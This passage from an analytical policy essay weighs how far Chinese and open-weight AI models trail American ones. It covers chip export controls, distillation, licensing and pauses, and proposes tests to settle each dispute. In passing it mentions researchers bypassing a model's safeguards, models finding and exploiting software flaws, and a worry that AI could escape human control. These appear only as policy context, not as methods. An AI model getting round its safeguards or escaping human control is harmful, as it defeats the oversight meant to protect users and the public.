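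This explanation weakens Huang's case for sales. If American chips help keep Chinese models close, selling China more of them would bring those models closer. And if China can't replace the chips before 2029, it will need American ones until then whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell them. It may need them for longer, since Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts a lag in compute for about ten years while its chip industry catches up.

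Huang's best reply is about software. Chinese developers who have to use domestic chips might write tools that run on many kinds of chip, and the rest of the world might adopt them. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport, calls this "the real nightmare scenario" for Nvidia. It could happen even if Huawei didn't match Nvidia's output. But it would mainly threaten Nvidia's business and American influence over how people build AI, and would not by itself give China the chips to train a better model.

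The claim that China will soon make its own chips whatever Washington does contradicts the claim that chip sales will keep it dependent. Huang avoids this contradiction by saying that the controls themselves sped up China's efforts. American Affairs (2026) also says that the controls pushed the Chinese industry forward "on a compressed timetable", and that replacing foreign chipmaking equipment is now Beijing's top industrial priority.

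Anthropic's paper has a smaller inconsistency about chips. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres are "globally prevalent", and China can export its older chips because it uses American ones at home. Yet Chinese chip production is weak in the same scenario, and the paper forecasts that Huawei's output will be only 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. These claims are consistent only if the data centres are numerous but mostly small.

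Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would count against the claim that American policy can't slow China. It would still be shorter than the 12-month low end of Anthropic's range, and it would be hard to tell how much of it was due to chips.

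### Chips in January, models in June

In January 2026, the Commerce Department made it easier to sell H200 chips to China, then in June it ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners. It seems odd to let a rival buy the chips to build strong models while denying it the models.

The decisions concerned different actors and dangers. The June order covered every foreign national, including those of allied countries, and followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. An attacker who did the same could misuse the model that day, whereas a chip sold in January would contribute to a new model only months later. An official could believe that a dangerous model needs immediate action and that a limited number of chips is harmless without making contradictory assumptions about speed.

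The two policies could still undermine each other. If chip sales halved the American advantage in compute, the formula used earlier implies that China's lag would shrink by a little over three months. If the lag is four months, that would remove most of the time a restriction on models could gain. Actual sales were much too small to do this, since the licences for ByteDance and Tencent covered far fewer chips than smugglers had reportedly brought in. Licences for millions of H200s would have put the two policies in serious conflict.

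### Are open models level with the frontier or too weak to be dangerous?

Critics also commonly accuse defenders of open weights of calling open models as good as the best closed ones when describing the benefits, and too far behind to be dangerous when discussing the risks. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes limits on open weights, contradicts itself about the lag. The headline puts China ahead, while the text says China is "closing the gap quickly". But editors often write the headlines, and neither statement is a claim that open models are harmless.

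The industry's open letter doesn't fit the charge of contradiction either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter does not directly mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it makes no claim about how far behind their models are. The letter says defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, which would be a strange argument if open models were too weak to matter. The AI Frontiers essay of August 2025 did play down the danger, but its reason was that even the best models gave bad actors little help. OpenAI relied on gpt-oss being less capable than closed models, but only to justify releasing that model. None of these texts supports the charge, so it should be dropped.

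For some capabilities, both halves of the charge can be partly true. In August 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but well behind it at turning flaws into attacks. A defender who only wants to find and repair flaws might see little difference between them, while an attacker would prefer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's weakness at building attacks is not very reassuring, because skilled attackers can do the remaining work themselves and the model could already build some attacks on its own.

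Critics accuse Anthropic of inconsistency too. Masnick (2026) says in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company opposes a ban but wants to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models*. He would restrict chips and distillation, and require safety tests for both open and closed models.

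Letting people use a product while restricting how companies make it is not contradictory. Masnick has a better point about the effect. Amodei says it is difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models, so the most capable ones would probably fail a strict test of safeguards, and more would fail as open models became more capable. An American testing law could then in effect ban the best American open models, while Moonshot could keep publishing its own.

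### Allies who need different facts

ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Amodei and Huang both warned against a crackdown on open weights. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States, and he thinks that for this danger it is "irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights". He wants to slow China by withholding chips, which Huang wants to sell. They may also come to disagree about open weights, because Amodei's safety tests might stop an American company from publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. This mix of agreement and disagreement fits Weber and Renbarger's (2026) claim that K3 "scrambles alliances" in Silicon Valley and Washington.

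In July, Anthropic and Sacks agreed that China was catching up quickly but drew opposite conclusions. On the day Moonshot announced K3, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation and wanted tighter export controls. A day later, Sacks was calling for less regulation at home. They could accept the same lag and still disagree about whether policies aimed at China could lengthen it.

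Supporters of chip controls want different things from them. Some would give up the American advantage in return for a treaty. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing did not welcome this combination, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes its reply to Amodei's September essay. In the newsletter post *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about the controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. Supporters can agree on the controls until China offers a deal, and then disagree about whether to lift them.

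Some opponents may agree about China's speed. In September, just after Amodei called for slower progress, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who say that both sides want to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts are right that both want to keep the American lead.

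Johnson's and Amodei's claims can also both be true. Follower B from the opening section gets most of its progress from the leader. It overtakes a leader that stops for long enough but never catches one that continues at half speed. Johnson and Amodei could both believe that China resembles follower B, but they would still disagree about how much AI companies need to slow down, since Johnson thinks the companies can regulate themselves.

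Bauschard sees a "deeper contradiction" in Amodei's September essay. Amodei wants the United States to lead in a technology that he fears could escape human control. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes that powerful, anyone should assume the United States would still control it. This is a good objection to treating a lead as a form of safety, but it is not a conflict about speed, because it would apply equally if China were ten years behind.

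### The speed each side needs

The table gives the assumption about speed that each main argument depends on. Some sides appear twice because their supporters need different facts.

| Policy | Side | Speed assumed | Observation that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | For | China needs years to replace American chips, and AI becomes decisive before then | Chinese models stay about four months behind for years after strict enforcement begins |
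| Chip export controls | Against, because controls can't slow China | Chinese developers keep up whatever chips Washington withholds | The lag grows to a year after China loses smuggled and rented chips, with distillation unchanged |
| Chip export controls | Against, because sales preserve dependence | Chinese chips become competitive soon under a ban, and much later with American sales | Chinese companies switch to domestic chips even when they can freely buy American ones |
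| Licensing | For | A foreign equivalent takes longer to arrive than the review lasts | Foreign developers repeatedly publish equivalents before American reviews end |
| Licensing | Against, because it loses the race | The lead is so short that reviews use up much of it | American developers keep the same lead after a year of compulsory reviews |
| Open weights | Keep dangerous models private | Most attackers would wait many months for a substitute | Equivalent open models appear within weeks whenever a developer withholds one |
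| Open weights | Publish | Attackers would soon get a substitute anyway, or defenders can act first | Attackers use a published model to do serious harm long before another source could have supplied it |
| Pause by one country | For | The follower's catch-up time is longer than the pause | Chinese progress barely slows when developers lose access to new American models |
| Pause by one country | Against | The follower draws level before the pause ends | Chinese progress nearly stops when that access ends |
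| Pause by treaty | For | A cheating country needs longer to catch up than inspectors need to find it | Inspectors take longer to find a hidden project than the project needs to catch up |

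## What evidence would settle the disagreement

Many of the assumptions in the last table are about measurable things. But a measurement is unlikely to change minds unless each side says beforehand what it expects, because people can easily explain a result away.

Both sides of an argument about Mythos Preview can claim that the same events support them, because neither said what would count as a disaster. When Anthropic announced the model in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats such warnings as testable predictions, because he thinks the open-weight GLM-5.3 has since given everyone that level of capability. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little sign of disaster and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself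 had leaked. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert largely kept his view but was "nervous about it", and admitted that he should have said what he meant by "fine".

### Five tests

The thresholds below are suggestions. Each side could change them before a test, but not afterwards.

| Question | Who could answer it | One prediction | The opposing prediction |
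|---|---|---|---|
| How far behind are open models on secret tests? | British and American government institutes | People who say China has caught up: under 4 months | People who think public tests flatter open models: 8 months or more |
| How much compute does distillation save? | Universities or developers of open models | Anthropic: at least threefold on most tasks | People who credit Chinese engineering: little outside mathematics and coding |
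| Are leaders holding back a larger lead? | Developers, reporting to a regulator | People who think so: the lag is months longer when counted from the end of training | People who say the lead is gone: about the same lag |
| Do chips decide who keeps up? | The US Commerce Department, with chip makers | Supporters of controls: developers who lose chips fall behind | People who say controls can't slow China: they keep up anyway |
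| How soon can a small group repeat a frontier result? | Outside testers with a fixed budget | Supporters of open release: within 6 months, even if the developer withholds its model | Supporters of withholding: over a year |

**Secret benchmarks.** UK AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 beside American models. They could run a broader comparison by writing new tasks after the models came out, running the open weights on their own computers, and giving every model the same tools and budget. Cloutier and colleagues did part of this by running most of the models themselves and using software from the time of each open model's release, but their tests were public. Testers have to send questions to a closed developer's servers, so they can safely use each secret question only once per developer.

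Published experiments on distillation have produced very different results. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. The Llama model's score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to 52–55%. On harder competition problems it scored only 12–16%, compared with 11% when trained on just the questions and final answers.

A student model that is already strong may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test before distillation from a larger Qwen model and 67.8% afterwards. When the training data left out the teacher's reasoning, the score fell to 31.4%. By contrast, *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model slightly beat a 235-billion-parameter one that took nearly 60,000 times as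 much compute to train. The 60,000-fold figure probably leaves out most of the compute used to train the small model before distillation, because the larger model has only about 29 times as many parameters.

A better experiment would start with a strong base model and train copies with and without outputs from American models, at several compute budgets. Researchers would test the copies on dozens of secret tasks and work out how much more compute a copy trained without those outputs needs to reach the same score. The ten runs in *DistillGuard* took only about 150 hours on a single chip. An experiment with realistic models would cost far more, but a government or a group of universities could pay for it.

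The experiment should also include a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner whose own company distils, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a head start, and that the major gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If so, the benefit of distillation should shrink as that training goes on. The essay also suggests that Chinese developers could hire experts to write data instead, but distil because it is much cheaper. Blocking distillation might then raise their costs more than it slowed them down.

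The result would help to decide which policy delays followers longer. In Gan's simpler formula, cutting a follower's own research by a small percentage lengthens its catch-up time by that percentage of its lag. Cutting what it borrows by the same percentage lengthens catch-up time by that percentage of the difference between catch-up time and lag. If a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If a follower with the same lag borrows only half its progress, a 10% cut in its research still adds 0.6 months, but a 10% cut in what it borrows adds only 0.2. The case for chip controls over measures against distillation therefore gets stronger as borrowing falls below about 80% of progress. But borrowing includes reading papers and hiring staff, so an experiment on distillation would measure only part of it.

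**Training dates.** Developers could give a regulator the date each model finished training, the date staff began using it, and its scores at the time. The regulator could publish them six months later, when they would be less useful to competitors. Anthropic's August risk report already disclosed an unreleased model that outperformed Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Chinese developers would have to report their dates too, or the comparison would make them look further behind than they are.

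A count of the chips each developer can use would help settle the disagreement. A national total isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many chips Moonshot can use. Epoch AI's Ho says there is not enough data on developers' overall compute budgets, as opposed to the compute they used for particular models. The Commerce Department knows how many chips it has licensed, but counting smuggled and rented ones would require shipping records, data-centre power use or chips that report their location.

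*Will It Mythos?* (2026) informally tested whether other models could repeat a frontier result. It took nine software flaws that Mythos had found, restored the code from before each repair, and checked whether the other models could find the flaws without being told where to look. As far as the author knows, all nine became public too late to be in the models' training data. Nine flaws are too few to settle much, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

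A larger test could give a small team $10,000 and no special access, and have it try each month to build a working attack like one from the frontier model until it succeeded. Epoch AI's Firefox attack with GLM-5.3, published about six months after the Mythos announcement, is a rough first result. That attack took expert researchers and over $100,000, so a small group would probably have needed longer.

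### Did withholding Mythos slow its spread?

If followers advance mainly by distillation, they should take longer to match a withheld model than a publicly sold one, because they can't train on the withheld model's outputs. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, June 2026) reported that many people were confidently predicting effects from delayed or limited American releases. But Xu, who had visited the three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation, thought "the Mythos/Fable drama doesn't matter here".

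The public could not use any Mythos-class model from Anthropic between 7 April and 9 June. On a pure distillation theory, those 63 days should add about two months to the usual time that followers need. The comparison below uses Fable 5 as a stand-in for Mythos Preview on the two general measures:

| Measure | Time to match Mythos, from 7 April | Comparable times for models on open sale |
|---|---|---|
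| Cloutier and colleagues' average of agent tests | 3.6 months (Kimi K3) | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Cyber capabilities | About 5 months, by Anthropic researchers' judgement | 4–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 6.9 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 2–3 months |

The first measure suggests that withholding Mythos made no difference, the second is inconclusive, and the third suggests a long delay. The third exaggerates the delay because the 2–3 months are lags at release, counted only from the newest American model that each Kimi model matched. Overall, the evidence for a delay is weak.

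This is a poor test of distillation in any case. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in cyber capabilities, went on sale in April, so Chinese developers had another strong model to distill. They could also use Fable 5 for three days in June and again from July. They also learned from Anthropic's announcement what was possible, which may have helped them even without access to the withheld model. A better test would compare how soon followers matched a skill that only the withheld model had with how soon they matched skills found in models they could buy access to.

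### The measures against distillation

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models, and a White House memo on distillation followed (Fudan University, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that by late November OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

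Moonshot's next models should therefore be informative. Anthropic should predict that they will fall further behind on secret tests, while people who credit Moonshot's engineers should predict that they won't. But if Google's models are nearly as good to distill from, Moonshot could keep pace even if it depends on distillation. Constantin also reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, though a single delay could have many causes.

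The bigger problem is that, because of the November rule on rented chips, Chinese developers are losing access to teacher models and chips in the same few months. If their lag grows in 2027, supporters of each measure can say that their measure caused it.

Comparing developers would help, because some Chinese companies rely more on rented chips and others more on the outputs of American models, so the two measures should hurt them differently. American followers are also a useful comparison, because chip controls don't limit them and some of them also distil. *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. If followers in both countries fell back after the leaders blocked distillation, the loss of distillation would be the likely cause. If only the Chinese followers fell back, chip controls would be a better explanation, provided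 the leaders had blocked both groups equally.

### The easing of chip sales

The January 2026 rule on H200 chips is so far a poor test of whether compute matters, because deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began only in August and their licences cover far fewer chips than smugglers have reportedly brought in. A close race in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of what large legal sales would do.

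If the deliveries continue, ByteDance and Tencent should gain on Chinese competitors without licences during 2027. Anthropic should expect a clear gain, and people who think chips matter less should expect little gain. Both companies were already rich, though, and may have received licences because they were strong customers. Analysts would therefore have to compare their progress before and after the chips arrived.

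Nobody seems to have published a study of any of these three episodes that deals with the confounders. Commey proposes records that would make such studies easier. Somebody would note when each model was announced, when it was first sold, when its weights were published, and when particular groups could actually use it. Cloud companies would record evasion of account bans and refusals of legitimate defensive work, and security teams would record how long they took to install a tested fix after getting a model. Commey also wants developers to say in advance what would make them reconsider a release decision, such as a new foreign model or a large fall in running costs.

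### If the lag were 12 months instead of four

Suppose secret tests showed that Chinese and open-weight models trailed by 12 months, not four. **Every assumption in the second column is invented:**

| Policy | Invented assumption | With a 4-month lag | With a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | The United States needs a 12-month lead, and stricter enforcement would double its compute advantage | The lag rises to about 7 months, which is too short | The lead is already long enough, and stricter enforcement raises it to about 15 months |
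| Licensing | A review takes 6 months | The review delays public access by 4 months, and the last 2 only hold back the American company | The review delays public access by all 6 months |
| Open weights | Until a substitute appears, publishing causes 5 more attacks a month than it prevents, and its other benefits are worth preventing 40 attacks | 20 extra attacks, so publishing is better | 60 extra attacks, so withholding is better |
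| A pause by one country | The pause lasts 6 months, and followers get half their progress from the leader | Followers catch up after 5.5 months, before the pause ends | Followers need 16.6 months, so the leader keeps its lead |

The chip row uses the earlier formula, in which doubling the compute advantage adds a little over three months to any lag. A longer lag makes the goal easier to reach but weakens the case for tightening the controls further. It might also mean the existing controls are working, so it would not be a reason to drop them.

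Licensing and a national pause both look better with a 12-month lag, although slower spread also makes approval before release less necessary.

The decision on open weights changes at a lag of eight months only because of the invented values. If the other benefits were worth as much as preventing 200 attacks, publishing would be better at either lag. Someone who thinks one of the extra attacks could cause a pandemic might withhold the model at either lag.

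### Who should change their mind?

If secret tests showed a long lag, Sacks should worry less about a 30-day review, and supporters of open weights should be less willing to say that an equivalent will soon be available anyway. If Chinese models kept pace after losing access to both American teacher models and American chips, Anthropic should give up its hope of a 12–24 month lead, and supporters of a long American pause should seek a treaty instead.

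Evidence about how fast capabilities spread should hardly change some positions. People who oppose licensing because it gives the government a "kill switch", and people who fear that a few companies will control AI, are making judgements about power. Amodei's concern about engineered viruses depends on how much harm one failure could do, so evidence of a shorter lag need not change his mind.

Ding and Anthropic could agree on every measurement of the lag and still disagree about chip controls, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and Ding doesn't. Evidence about how quickly AI improves its own research, or how quickly armies and businesses put it to use, would bear on that dispute more directly.

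### Forecasts and incentives

Few people have made forecasts precise enough to score. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks forecasters to predict the American lead on several benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It opened in June 2025 and is due to resolve in June 2027, but has attracted only 11 forecasters. scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level on Epoch AI's index in March 2027 will also be easy to check.

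State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* considers a prediction that a Chinese developer will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. As of 3 December, that had not happened on the index Raschka chose. A few days in first place on one leaderboard would be little evidence of the usual lag. Dborin found that the lag on a coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. A bet on the lag therefore needs to specify the test, the eligible models and the point from which the lag is measured.

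A useful forecast would also state the policy it assumes. The 12–24 month lead in Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* depends on Washington closing the loopholes in its export controls. If Washington leaves them open, a shorter lead in 2028 won't prove the forecast wrong. Forecasters could give two estimates of the lead, one for strict enforcement and one for present policy.

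Many people who report on the lag have something to gain from it. Commey points out that closed developers earn subscription revenue and collect usage data whether or not withholding a model makes anyone safer. Companies that publish weights can win users and undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. A closed developer also has reason to tell customers that its lead is large and officials that China is close behind. Chinese developers benefit from flattering test scores and from playing down distillation.

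Governments have incentives too. American officials who blame distillation for Kimi K3 don't have to explain why chip controls failed to prevent it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers found evidence for the accusation lacking. The British and American institutes are better placed than the companies to run secret tests, but they also work for governments with policies to defend. They could reduce that problem by publishing their methods and predictions before testing and letting outside researchers check the results.
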